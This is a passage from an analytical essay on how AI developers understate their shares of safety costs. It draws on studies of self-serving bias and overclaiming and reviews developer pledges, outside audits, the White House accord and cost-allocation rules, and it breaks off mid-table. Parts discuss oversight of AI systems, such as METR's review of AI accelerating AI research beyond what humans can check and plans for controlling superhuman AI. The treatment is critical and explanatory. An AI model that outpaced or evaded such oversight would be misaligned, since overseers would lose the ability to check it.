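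Adding a rule can only increase the shortfall or leave it the same. If the regulator also allowed developers to pay in proportion to profit, and B had made a loss, B would offer nothing and the total would fall to 35% or less.

Contributions can fall short even if developers move only part of the way toward the rule that is cheapest for them. Suppose revenue is the fair basis and each developer offers the midpoint between its revenue share and its cheapest share. A would offer 42.5%, B 27.5%, C 9% and D 1%, leaving 20% unpaid.

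The proof does not explain why a developer would choose the rule that costs it least. The developer might sincerely believe that the rule is the fairest, or it might choose the rule knowingly to save money. A developer can also offer too little under a rule that everyone accepts, if it overrates the work it has already done.

### Sincere bias about what is fair

Self-serving bias is the tendency to believe that what benefits oneself is also fair. Van Avermaet showed this bias in an experiment described in *Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011). Participants filled out questionnaires and then received money to divide between themselves and another person.

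Some participants learned that the other person had worked half as long and finished half as many questionnaires. They kept two thirds of the money on average, in proportion to the work. Others learned that the other person had worked twice as long and finished twice as many. A proportional share would have been one third, but they split the money equally. When only one measure, either time worked or questionnaires finished, favoured the participants, they tended to keep more than half, whichever measure it was.

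If the first two kinds of participant had to share one payment, they would claim two thirds and one half, or 117% in total. Such claims add up to too much for the same reason that offers to pay add up to too little. Each participant applied a principle that many people would accept, but which principle they applied depended on their position. They weren't simply greedy, since they could have kept everything.

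Kriss and colleagues tested whether the same bias affects views on climate costs. Their main analysis covered 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University in Beijing. Each student saw graphs of two parties' projected incomes and moved a slider to divide a cost between them. The researchers randomly gave each student one of three stories. In the first, the United States and China had to cut emissions. In the second, "Country A" and "Country B" had to build a dam, and in the third, two farmers had to divert a stream. The incomes and costs were the same in all three.

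| Story | Burden on China or its stand-in, according to Americans | According to Chinese students | Sum of the shares each group gave its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% | 84.6% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% | 99.7% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% | 96.9% |

In the first story, the Americans left 58.3% of the cost for their own country and the Chinese students accepted 26.3% for theirs, so 15.4% of the cost would go unpaid. When the researchers disguised the countries in the farmers' story, the shortfall almost vanished, and the small remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

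These students probably believed what they said. They received a fixed payment, their answers were anonymous, and they had nobody to bargain with, so a false answer would have gained them nothing. Nationality also seems to have mattered more than which university they attended. The 31 Carnegie Mellon students who saw the first story and were not US citizens gave China 33.2% of the burden on average, close to what both groups said when the countries were disguised.

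However, the disguised version left out relevant facts as well as names. Chinese students who read about the United States and China could think of America's past emissions, and American students could think of China's current ones, but the story about a dam had no equivalent of either. Part of the gap may therefore reflect real arguments about responsibility. Even so, each group would have had to give more weight to the argument that helped its own country, which is how self-serving bias usually works.

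The slider started at a random end of the scale, and the effect of its starting position also suggests that the students had a motive. Chinese students gave China about 9 percentage points less when the slider started with no burden on China than when it started with the full burden there, but only if the story named China. Among the Americans, those who called themselves very patriotic gave China about 13 points more than the others did.

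A student who moves a slider loses nothing by being generous, but the climate game in *What Is fair?* (Brick and Visser, 2015) was played for real money. The players came from the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Africa. In one version they represented their own country, and in the other they chose a principle before learning which country they would represent. Comparing the two versions showed that American and Chinese players used polluter-pays rules in line with their own financial interest.

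In bargaining, the bias can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate while a strike cost both sides money, and found that each side's view of a fair outcome favored itself. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments that trace failed negotiations to how people evaluate information. In one series, researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in the same road accident case. Both sides read the same documents, but each gave more weight to whatever supported its own case.

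Four developers could read the same compute and revenue figures and still disagree about what division is fair. Developer A could sincerely think that equal shares are fair because every developer needs the regulator equally, while Developer D could sincerely think that those who earn the most should contribute the most. More data might not bring them closer to agreement, because each could find support in it for its own view.

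### Choosing a convenient principle on purpose

A negotiator may also know which principle would cost their side the least. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) estimates what four rules would cost four parties to the climate talks. Two of the rules divide the right to emit, either equally per person or through an equal percentage cut for every party. The other two divide the cost, in proportion to either emissions or GDP. The table gives the estimates for a 15% cut in world emissions in 2020, as a percentage of each party's GDP.

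| Rule | EU | Developing countries, including China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 0.334 | −0.423 | 0.749 | 0.687 |
| Equal percentage cut | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| Cost in proportion to emissions (polluter pays) | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| Cost in proportion to GDP (ability to pay) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Each rule is the cheapest for exactly one party. The negative figure means that developing countries would make money under equal emissions per person, because they could sell the allowances they did not need. Based on the GDP figures in the same paper, that gain is about $197 billion, while the whole worldwide cut would cost about $53 billion. If each party used its cheapest rule, the EU, Russia and the United States would together offer less than $19 billion, and the developing countries would expect to receive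 ten times as much. The shortfall can therefore be larger than the total cost if a party would make money under one of the rules.

To test whether the parties favoured the rules that were cheapest for them, Lange and colleagues emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy in 2004. They asked how strongly each party would support each rule. Only 230 people replied, and of those who described their role, 18% had negotiated at a UN climate conference. The survey therefore mainly measured how people who were not negotiators saw each party's position.

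Respondents expected the EU to support the polluter-pays rule most (78% expected strong support), followed by ability to pay, equal percentage cuts and equal emissions per person. This is also the order from least to most expensive for the EU. The expected order for Russia matched its costs too. In a statistical analysis, higher costs to the EU, Russia and the United States were associated with weaker expected support from them.

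The other two cases are less clear. The respondents thought the United States would favour equal percentage cuts, which was the third cheapest rule for it. They thought it would like ability to pay least, although that was its cheapest rule in the table. The researchers point out that ability to pay was cheap for the United States only if developing countries grew as fast as forecast. At the incomes of the time, the rule would have cost the United States much more. For the developing countries, the researchers found no significant link between cost and expected support. That may be because the group included both fast-growing China and much poorer countries with different interests.

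People were also poor at recognising self-interest on their own side. Among respondents from developing countries, 75% said that material self-interest played an important role in those countries' position, compared with 97% of EU respondents. For the EU's position, 52% of EU respondents said the same, compared with 71% of those from developing countries. Similarly, a developer that accuses a rival of choosing a convenient principle may well be right but fail to see that it has done the same.

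The survey cannot show whether any government chose its principle cynically. Lange and colleagues say their results fit both a deliberate choice and an unconscious bias, and a government could easily be influenced by both. An official might calculate which rule is cheapest, argue for it in a speech and come to believe the argument.

The same difficulty would arise with developers, but time might provide some evidence. D now favours the revenue rule, under which it owes 1%. If D grew until it earned 40% of the industry's revenue, it would owe less under equal division. If it still argued for the revenue rule, that would show that it believed in the principle, whereas switching to equal division would show that its view followed its interest, though perhaps without D noticing.

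A developer can deliberately choose a rule that lowers its share without lying. Its lawyer can defend equal division with the same good arguments a philosopher would use, and omit the arguments for dividing by revenue. A regulator checking the four developers' submissions for false statements might find none, even though the shares they propose would leave 40% of its budget uncovered.

### Overrating work already done

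John Lennon said that he wrote about 70% of the lyrics of the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney put his own contribution at 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses these claims, which total 150%, to introduce research on overclaiming, which means taking more credit for shared work than one deserves.

In 1979 the psychologists Ross and Sicoly asked married couples what share of various household tasks each spouse did. According to Schroeder, each couple's two answers added up to 103% on average. The spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and making a mess, so the desire to look good can't be the whole explanation. People remember their own actions, good and bad, more easily than other people's.

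This suggests that overclaiming could sometimes make a share too high. Developers who behaved like these couples might also overrate their own contribution to the dangers of AI, and offer to take on too much under a polluter-pays rule. But a company's lawyers would probably stop it from admitting to more than its part in any harm.

When more people share the work, each has more of the others' contributions to overlook. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found in four studies that overclaiming grows with the size of the group. In one of the studies, the shares claimed by MBA students in study groups of eight or more added up to more than 140%. Schroeder says in a Medical Xpress article (2016) that the extent of overclaiming surprised people, who thought their own reports were accurate.

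Those students already belonged to their groups, so something other than group size might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore randomly put 339 visitors to a Chicago museum into teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip as many times as possible in one minute while a counter recorded the total. The shares that members claimed afterwards added up to an average of 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. In teams of six whose members did not first estimate what the others had done, the shares added up to about 123%.

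Claimed shares seem to add up to more when nobody can count the contributions. Academic co-authors' claimed shares of their joint papers totaled 140% on average. In the last of the four studies, 1,962 people online recalled groups they had belonged to, and the totals averaged 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. The online figures are the weakest, because people may best remember the groups in which they really did a lot, and nobody asked the other members.

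People can overclaim credit even when accuracy earns them more money. In *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023), 291 people solved riddles by online chat in teams of three, and each then divided 100% of the credit among the team. Outside raters read the chats and did the same, and participants earned more if their answers were close to the raters' average. The participants gave themselves 51% on average, while the raters gave them 33%. Participants divided the credit themselves, so they could not have forgotten that it had to add up to 100%. Inflated claims reduced their pay, so most of the error was probably sincere, although an accurate claim about themselves earned at most $1.

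People exaggerate on purpose as well. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) had people work in pairs and paid some of them to report their contribution truthfully and others to exaggerate it. Men and women overestimated their contributions equally when paid for the truth, but men exaggerated more than women when paid to exaggerate. A developer may overstate its past safety work for both reasons, because it remembers its own work best and saves money by valuing that work highly.

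A developer that has already done some of the work owes only the rest:

amount still owed = share × total cost − value of work already done

A developer that overrates its past work will underestimate what it still owes, even if it accepts its share and the total cost. Suppose four developers agree to split the cost of a $20 million test suite equally, so each owes $5 million. Each has already contributed code and staff time worth $3 million and still owes $2 million. If each values its contribution 20% too highly, at $3.6 million, it will offer only $1.4 million more. Together they will offer $5.6 million of the remaining $8 million, leaving 30% of that balance unpaid.

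The problem gets worse as the work nears completion. If each developer had already contributed $4 million, the same 20% error would come to $800,000, and each would offer only $200,000 of the $1 million it still owed, leaving the pool without 80% of the remaining money. The problem arises with staff time, software and shared research, which developers may have to value themselves. It does not arise with cash, because the pool's bank records show what everyone has paid.

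Developers may also disagree about whether past work should count. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues studied negotiators who had already won or lost against each other. They expected losers to treat the past as a reason for compensation and winners to treat it as irrelevant, and found that pairs with this history were less likely to reach a new agreement. A developer that spent heavily on safety before its rivals did will probably want credit for it, while one that spent little will prefer to start from zero. If each developer in the pool decides for itself, the early spender will subtract its past work from its bill, and the other will not add anything to make up the difference.

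### From people and states to companies

None of these studies tested an AI developer, and many of the participants were students. Most of the students who moved the slider in Pittsburgh and Beijing were between 18 and 20 and had never negotiated for anyone else or defended a figure to an auditor. But experience alone does not seem to prevent overclaiming. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* reports that most authors overrate their contributions to joint research, regardless of their position in the author list.

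The closest evidence about organisations comes from school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania. When they negotiate salaries, both sides look at what comparable districts pay. Researchers asked school board presidents and union leaders to list such districts, as Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, predicted that the unions would list districts with higher salaries than the boards did, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists differed more. The results supported both predictions.

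These were experienced people who spoke for organisations with real money at stake. But according to lecture notes from MIT, their answers may have been strategic, a third factor may have affected both the lists and the strikes, and the study was not an experiment. A union leader who lists only well-paid districts may be biased or may be deliberately making the case for higher pay.

Developers can choose their comparisons in the same way. Suppose a company spends 5% of its research budget on safety, and its three rivals spend 3%, 4% and 12%. The company can exclude the third rival because it is much smaller or builds a different kind of model, then claim to spend a larger share than any comparable company. The third rival can exclude the other two on the grounds that they don't take safety seriously.

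A company may correct some errors that an individual would miss, because its accountants have records of its spending and a lawyer may warn that an outsider will check the figure. But these people all work for the company, so they have a reason to correct errors that would raise its bill and overlook those that would lower it. A company can also assign someone to calculate its share under every possible rule, which few students with a slider would do. Deliberately choosing a favorable rule therefore carries over to companies more easily than sincere bias, because it requires only these calculations and an interest in saving money.

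Overclaiming may be weaker among AI developers if their contributions are easy to measure. There are a handful of frontier developers, about as many as the members of one of the museum's handgrip teams, where the excess averaged between 4% and 14%. But safety research is much harder to count than squeezes, and in that respect is more like writing a paper or solving a riddle.

Some studies found little unconscious bias, and Lange and colleagues cite Dahl and Ransom (1999) and Gächter and Riedl (2005) as examples. Dahl and Ransom studied tithing, in which church members donate a tenth of their income. A member who decided that an inheritance was not income would owe less. A developer that must decide which of its revenue comes from AI is in a similar position. But people who tithe may want to give the full amount for its own sake, while few companies want to pay a regulator for that reason.

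These findings are a good reason not to assume that every low offer comes from self-deception. But developers that knowingly choose the rules that give them the smallest shares leave the same 40% uncovered as developers that sincerely believe those rules are fair.

Companies also have reasons to promise too much. A pledge to spend generously on safety costs nothing to announce, and it may attract researchers, reassure customers or persuade a legislature that no law is needed. OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety was certainly not low. A large developer might also offer to pay for most of a shared test in the hope of influencing its contents. If A offered 60% and B offered 40% for this reason, while C and D still offered 9% and 1%, the total would be 110%.

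The shortfall is therefore likely only under some conditions. A developer has the most reason to name a low figure when the bill is binding, payment is due soon and few outsiders will see the calculation, and a high one when the announcement is public and payment is years away. In the second case, the self-assessed shares may add up to the full cost, and money will be missing only if developers later pay less than they promised.

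### Whose share is too low?

If the four developers' offers add up to 60% of the cost, the other 40% is unpaid, whichever fairness rule is used. Identifying which developer has offered too little requires a rule for what each should have offered. The table shows how many percentage points each of the four offers falls below that developer's share under each rule.

| If the fair rule is | A | B | C | D | Total |
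|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Revenue | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Training compute | 25 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| AI spending | 5 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 40 |

The total shortfall is always 40 points, but who is responsible for it depends on the rule. A and B have offered their full shares under equal division, and C and D have under the revenue rule. Each developer can therefore agree that there is a shortfall and truthfully say that, by its own principle, it didn't cause the shortfall. A journalist who reports that "A has offered 35 points less than it owes" has taken a side on which rule is fair, perhaps without realising it.

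The experiments avoided this problem in different ways. The handgrips had counters. In the riddle experiment, the average claim of 51% proved that people overclaimed, because three people's true shares must average one third. But any one person who claimed 51% might have done that much of the work, so Lepper and colleagues needed the outside raters to judge individual claims. The raters could also be wrong, because they saw only the chat and could not know who had been thinking silently.

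In the climate study, the disguised story about a dam provides a benchmark of about 34% for China. By that standard, the Americans asked China for about 8 percentage points too much and the Chinese students accepted about 7 too little, so the two groups were almost equally biased. The story left out past emissions, so someone who thinks they matter would reject the benchmark and might conclude that only the Americans were wrong.

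Conversely, a total of 100% doesn't show that everyone has paid a fair share. If A offered 50%, B 40%, C 9% and D 1%, the regulator would have all the money it needed, but under the revenue rule A would still be 10 points short and B would be paying the difference.

When developers have a duty to test their own models, their shares don't have to add up to a common total, so adding up their figures can't show that any of them is too low. If a developer says it should spend 5% of its research budget on this testing, we could show that the figure is too low only by using a standard for how much testing its models need.

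## What AI developers have promised and delivered

AI developers have made many public promises about safety. Because developers choose what to promise, their promises show how much they thought they should do, or how much they wanted others to think they would do. Their later conduct shows whether they kept those promises, though a developer can keep its promises and still have promised too little.

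### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about any they found. Four more companies joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

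All 12 frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only eight gave conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven committed the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a developer can follow the rest of its framework and still miss a dangerous ability.

A developer can also interpret its promise narrowly. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups worried in 2025 that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through a new way of releasing models. That March, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published its safety documentation weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read how Google had tested it. Whether the documentation was late depends on whether an experimental version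 counts as a release.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment of developers' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

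The table gives the grades of the top four companies in four of the six categories. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

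Only five of the nine companies completed the survey. Mistral, which did not, told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Its customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and Mistral argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but customers can remove controls as well as add them. It also doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, still had no full safety framework, when Meta has also released open models and did publish one.

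The reviewers may be stricter than most experts. As Axios notes, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. A different panel might have given every company a higher grade but ranked them in the same order.

The reviewers graded companies against an absolute standard, so a low grade does not show that a company is doing less than its share. If the whole industry does too little, even a company doing more than its share can get a D. The index is more useful as evidence of how promises have changed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of them now make such a pause depend on what competitors do.

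### Promises that depend on rivals

Each of the three leading laboratories has allowed for the possibility that its rivals will be less careful.

| Policy | Holds whatever rivals do | May depend on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety; take the precautions it lists for itself | Stronger safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry; long pauses in development |
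| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Test for listed dangers; announce any relaxation; stay more protective than the careless rival | How strong its safeguards must be against a danger that a rival has already released |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (2025) | No separate list | Potentially any of its protocols, if other developers do not adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's policy has the clearest conditions for relaxing a safeguard. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, and judge that relaxing its own safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy has no such test. The company reasons that some precautions do society little good unless every developer with a similar model takes them.

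This reasoning depends on the difference between absolute risk, which is the total danger from a developer's models, and marginal risk, which is only the danger those models add to what other developers have already created. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers both, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Suppose a careless rival has released a model that creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year. If Anthropic released an equally capable model without safeguards, the chance might rise only to 2.2%, because most attackers could already use the first one. If Anthropic held its model back, it might lose $5 billion in sales to the rival and prevent only that 0.2 percentage point increase. The lost sales would also leave it with less money for safety research and less influence over the industry.

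A developer can get its rivals to do more by making its own promise depend on what they do. In the earlier example of two developers buying safety work in $10 million blocks, A would do best by buying none if B bought two blocks unconditionally. But suppose B promises to buy two blocks if A buys at least two, and only one block otherwise. A now gains $19 million by buying two blocks, compared with at most $15 million by buying fewer. Both developers get the safer result, as long as A believes B's promise and each can see what the other has bought.

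Problems arise when developers act on what they expect rivals to do. Suppose that two developers each have a dangerous, unreleased model, and each expects the other to release first. Each correctly calculates that, if the other does so, its own release would add only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Both then release, and the risk rises from zero to 2.2%. They have the same excuse as Finley's idle swimmers, each of whom could say that helping alone would have changed nothing.

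Such clauses can also tie the industry's standards to those of its least careful member. If a rival's safeguards stop 40% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could satisfy the requirement to be more protective than the rival by stopping 41%. OpenAI's other condition, that the relaxation must not meaningfully increase overall risk, would probably prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

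A clause that lets a developer relax a burdensome safeguard seems reasonable if it applies only after a rival has released an equally dangerous model and an outside body has confirmed this. A forecast that a rival will release one should not be enough. The clause should also require the developer to restore the safeguard if the rival improves its safety.

A developer's testing and reporting shouldn't depend on what its rivals do. If one developer stops publishing its test results, the public knows less about AI, so the other developers' results become more valuable.

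Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar distinction in September 2026. He wanted the industry to slow down together, but he committed Anthropic on its own to "embedded evaluators", outside teams that have desks at the company and almost the same access as its risk staff, and that may publish what they find. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei described had been compulsory in the EU since August 2025. A developer deserves less credit for promising what the law already requires.

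### A risk estimate just below the threshold

Anthropic had already given unusual access to METR, an outside non-profit that tests frontier models. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Developers watch this speedup closely because AI that builds better AI could make progress too fast for anyone to check.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

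In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

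Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader who saw only the public one would probably have thought the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also estimated the speed-up as of October. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This later estimate cannot prove that the August report was wrong, because the pace may have changed in between, so the private figures from August are better evidence about that report.

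Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

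This episode concerns an estimate of risk, so it is only indirect evidence about how developers assess their shares. It would matter directly under a rule that gave riskier developers more duties, because a developer that rounded down its risk estimate would then have fewer.

It is also unclear whether a low or a high figure better served Anthropic's interests. A low figure kept the company below its own threshold, but a high one may have appealed to investors as evidence that research was speeding up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic envisaged a value of more than $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus.

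METR had also criticised an earlier report, objecting in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Two errors in the same direction are suggestive, but both come from one company that let outsiders review its work, and outsiders can't catch a developer understating its private estimates if it shows them to nobody.

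### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power that the company had "secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never given it anything close to 20%. These people may have had grievances, and OpenAI had not published figures that would confirm or refute their account. But the promise was to last until July 2027, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year.

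The wording also made the promise much smaller than many people assumed. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise would cover only 20 units, even if the company's supply then tripled every year.

| July | Total computing power | Promised to safety | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

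By the third year, the company could keep its promise with less than 1% of its computing power. A promise of 20% of each year's total would have required 540 units in 2026, or 27 times as much.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). To reach 20% of the same total, it would have to use more than three times as much. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since OpenAI's promise referred to all the computing power it had secured, while Anthropic's figure excludes computing power used to serve customers. That week may also have been unusual, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work.

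Still, a published figure lets outsiders notice if the fraction falls. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three measurements for tracking AI development, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three. If OpenAI had published such a figure every month from July 2023, outsiders could have checked whether the team was getting the promised fifth of computing power without relying on anonymous sources.

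OpenAI named a high figure and then apparently did not deliver it, which does not fit the simplest version of the prediction that developers will name low figures. Companies likewise made strong pledges to pause while the danger seemed distant, then weakened them as it came closer. One would expect this if companies promise generously when they do not yet have to act on the promise. But they may also have learned that their early danger levels were badly chosen, or found that rivals were catching up faster than expected.

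### The same promises from six unlike companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

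The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports.

The original text had no deadlines. The companies and the government agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as Stan reports.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
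|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team; hire the outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

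The lack of detail probably helps explain why six such different companies could accept the same promises. They had no common cost to divide, so they did not have to agree on a formula for dividing it. Each company also sets its own minimum standards for safety work. One might require its models to pass 50 tests before release and another five, and both could meet the January deadline. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could narrow such differences.

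Nvidia is the oddest member of the group because it makes most of its money by selling chips, including to other signatories. The accord still applies to it, since it develops AI models and has published a safety framework for them. Suppose the four layers cost any company $10 million a year, plus $5 million for each frontier model. If Nvidia had one such model and OpenAI had five, Nvidia would pay $15 million and OpenAI $35 million. Equal duties would cost OpenAI more than twice as much, which seems fair as far as the models are concerned.

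The accord does not cover Nvidia's larger role in AI as a chip supplier, because its four layers concern a company's own models. Even a perfect audit of Nvidia's models would not show who buys its chips or what they train with them. Under the benefit principle, Nvidia should arguably pay more than it would for its one model alone, since it profits whenever another developer trains a larger one.

Nvidia could give officials an independent check on developers' own records of computing power by confidentially reporting its largest chip sales. Officials could then look for developers whose figures seem too low for the number of chips they have. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the check would be incomplete unless those companies also reported their largest customers. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest cloud companies, did not sign the accord.

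## Setting shares without relying on self-assessment

The six companies that signed the White House accord could each decide how much to do because they had no shared costs to cover, but New York's regulator does. In the example with four developers, A, B, C and D offered the smallest shares they could defend, and the regulator collected only $12 million of the $20 million it needed. It could raise the rest in several ways, the simplest of which takes only basic arithmetic.

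### Rescaling the offers

The regulator can multiply every offer by the same number so that the shares add up to 1:

share = developer's offer ÷ sum of all offers

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 25% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Share after rescaling | 41.7% | 41.7% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Share after rescaling if A offers only 10% | 22.2% | 55.6% | 20% | 2.2% |

Rescaling gives the right answer if all the developers understate their shares by the same proportion, but these four didn't. If revenue is the fair basis, C and D offered exactly their fair shares, and rescaling makes them contribute two thirds more. A offered less than half of its 60% share and still contributes well under that share after rescaling.

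The developers would also soon learn to offer less. If A cuts its offer from 25% to 10%, its bill falls from $8.3 million to $4.4 million, while B's rises to $11.1 million. B's best response is to cut its own offer. A developer that offers nothing pays nothing, as long as another developer offers something. If all four cut their offers in the same proportion, their bills stay the same, so only a developer that doesn't join in pays more. Rescaling might therefore work once, if the regulator announced it after the offers had arrived. The regulator could set minimum offers, but it would need an allocation rule to do so.

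### Letting developers judge one another

A developer is a poor judge of its own share but may judge its rivals' shares reasonably well. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) proposes a method in which each party reports only how much the others should pay relative to one another. A party's report does not affect its own share. If all the reports fit a single division of the cost, the method produces that division.

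Suppose developers X, Y and Z must share a bill. Y reports that Z should pay half as much as X. Z reports that Y should pay half as much as X, and X reports that Y and Z should pay the same. To calculate X's share, the rule counts X as 1 and adds what the other two reported about each other relative to X:

X's share = 1 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 50%

Y and Z each pay 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 25%.

Suppose X reports instead that Y should pay twice as much as Z. X's share is still 50%, but Y's rises to 28.6% and Z's falls to 20%, which leaves 1.4% of the bill unpaid. De Clippel and colleagues prove that with three parties, this is the only rule that meets their conditions, and that it leaves part of the bill unpaid whenever the reports conflict. Rescaling the shares to total 100% would raise X's to 50.7%, so X's report would again affect what X pays.

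With four or more parties, the shares can always add up to 1. The rule divides the bill into as many equal portions as there are parties. In each portion, one party pays what remains after the rule sets the others' shares without using that party's report.

Suppose A and B judge their rivals by equal division, while C and D judge theirs by revenue. In the first $5 million part, A pays the remainder. The rule sets B's share from the reports of C and D, who both say that A should pay twice as much as B. D reports that C should pay 0.3 times as much as B, and C reports that D should pay a thirtieth as much as B. B's share of this part is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 0.3 + 0.033), or 30%. The table gives the results for all four parts. Where two reports cover the same pair, the rule uses their average.

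| Who pays the remainder | A | B | C | D |
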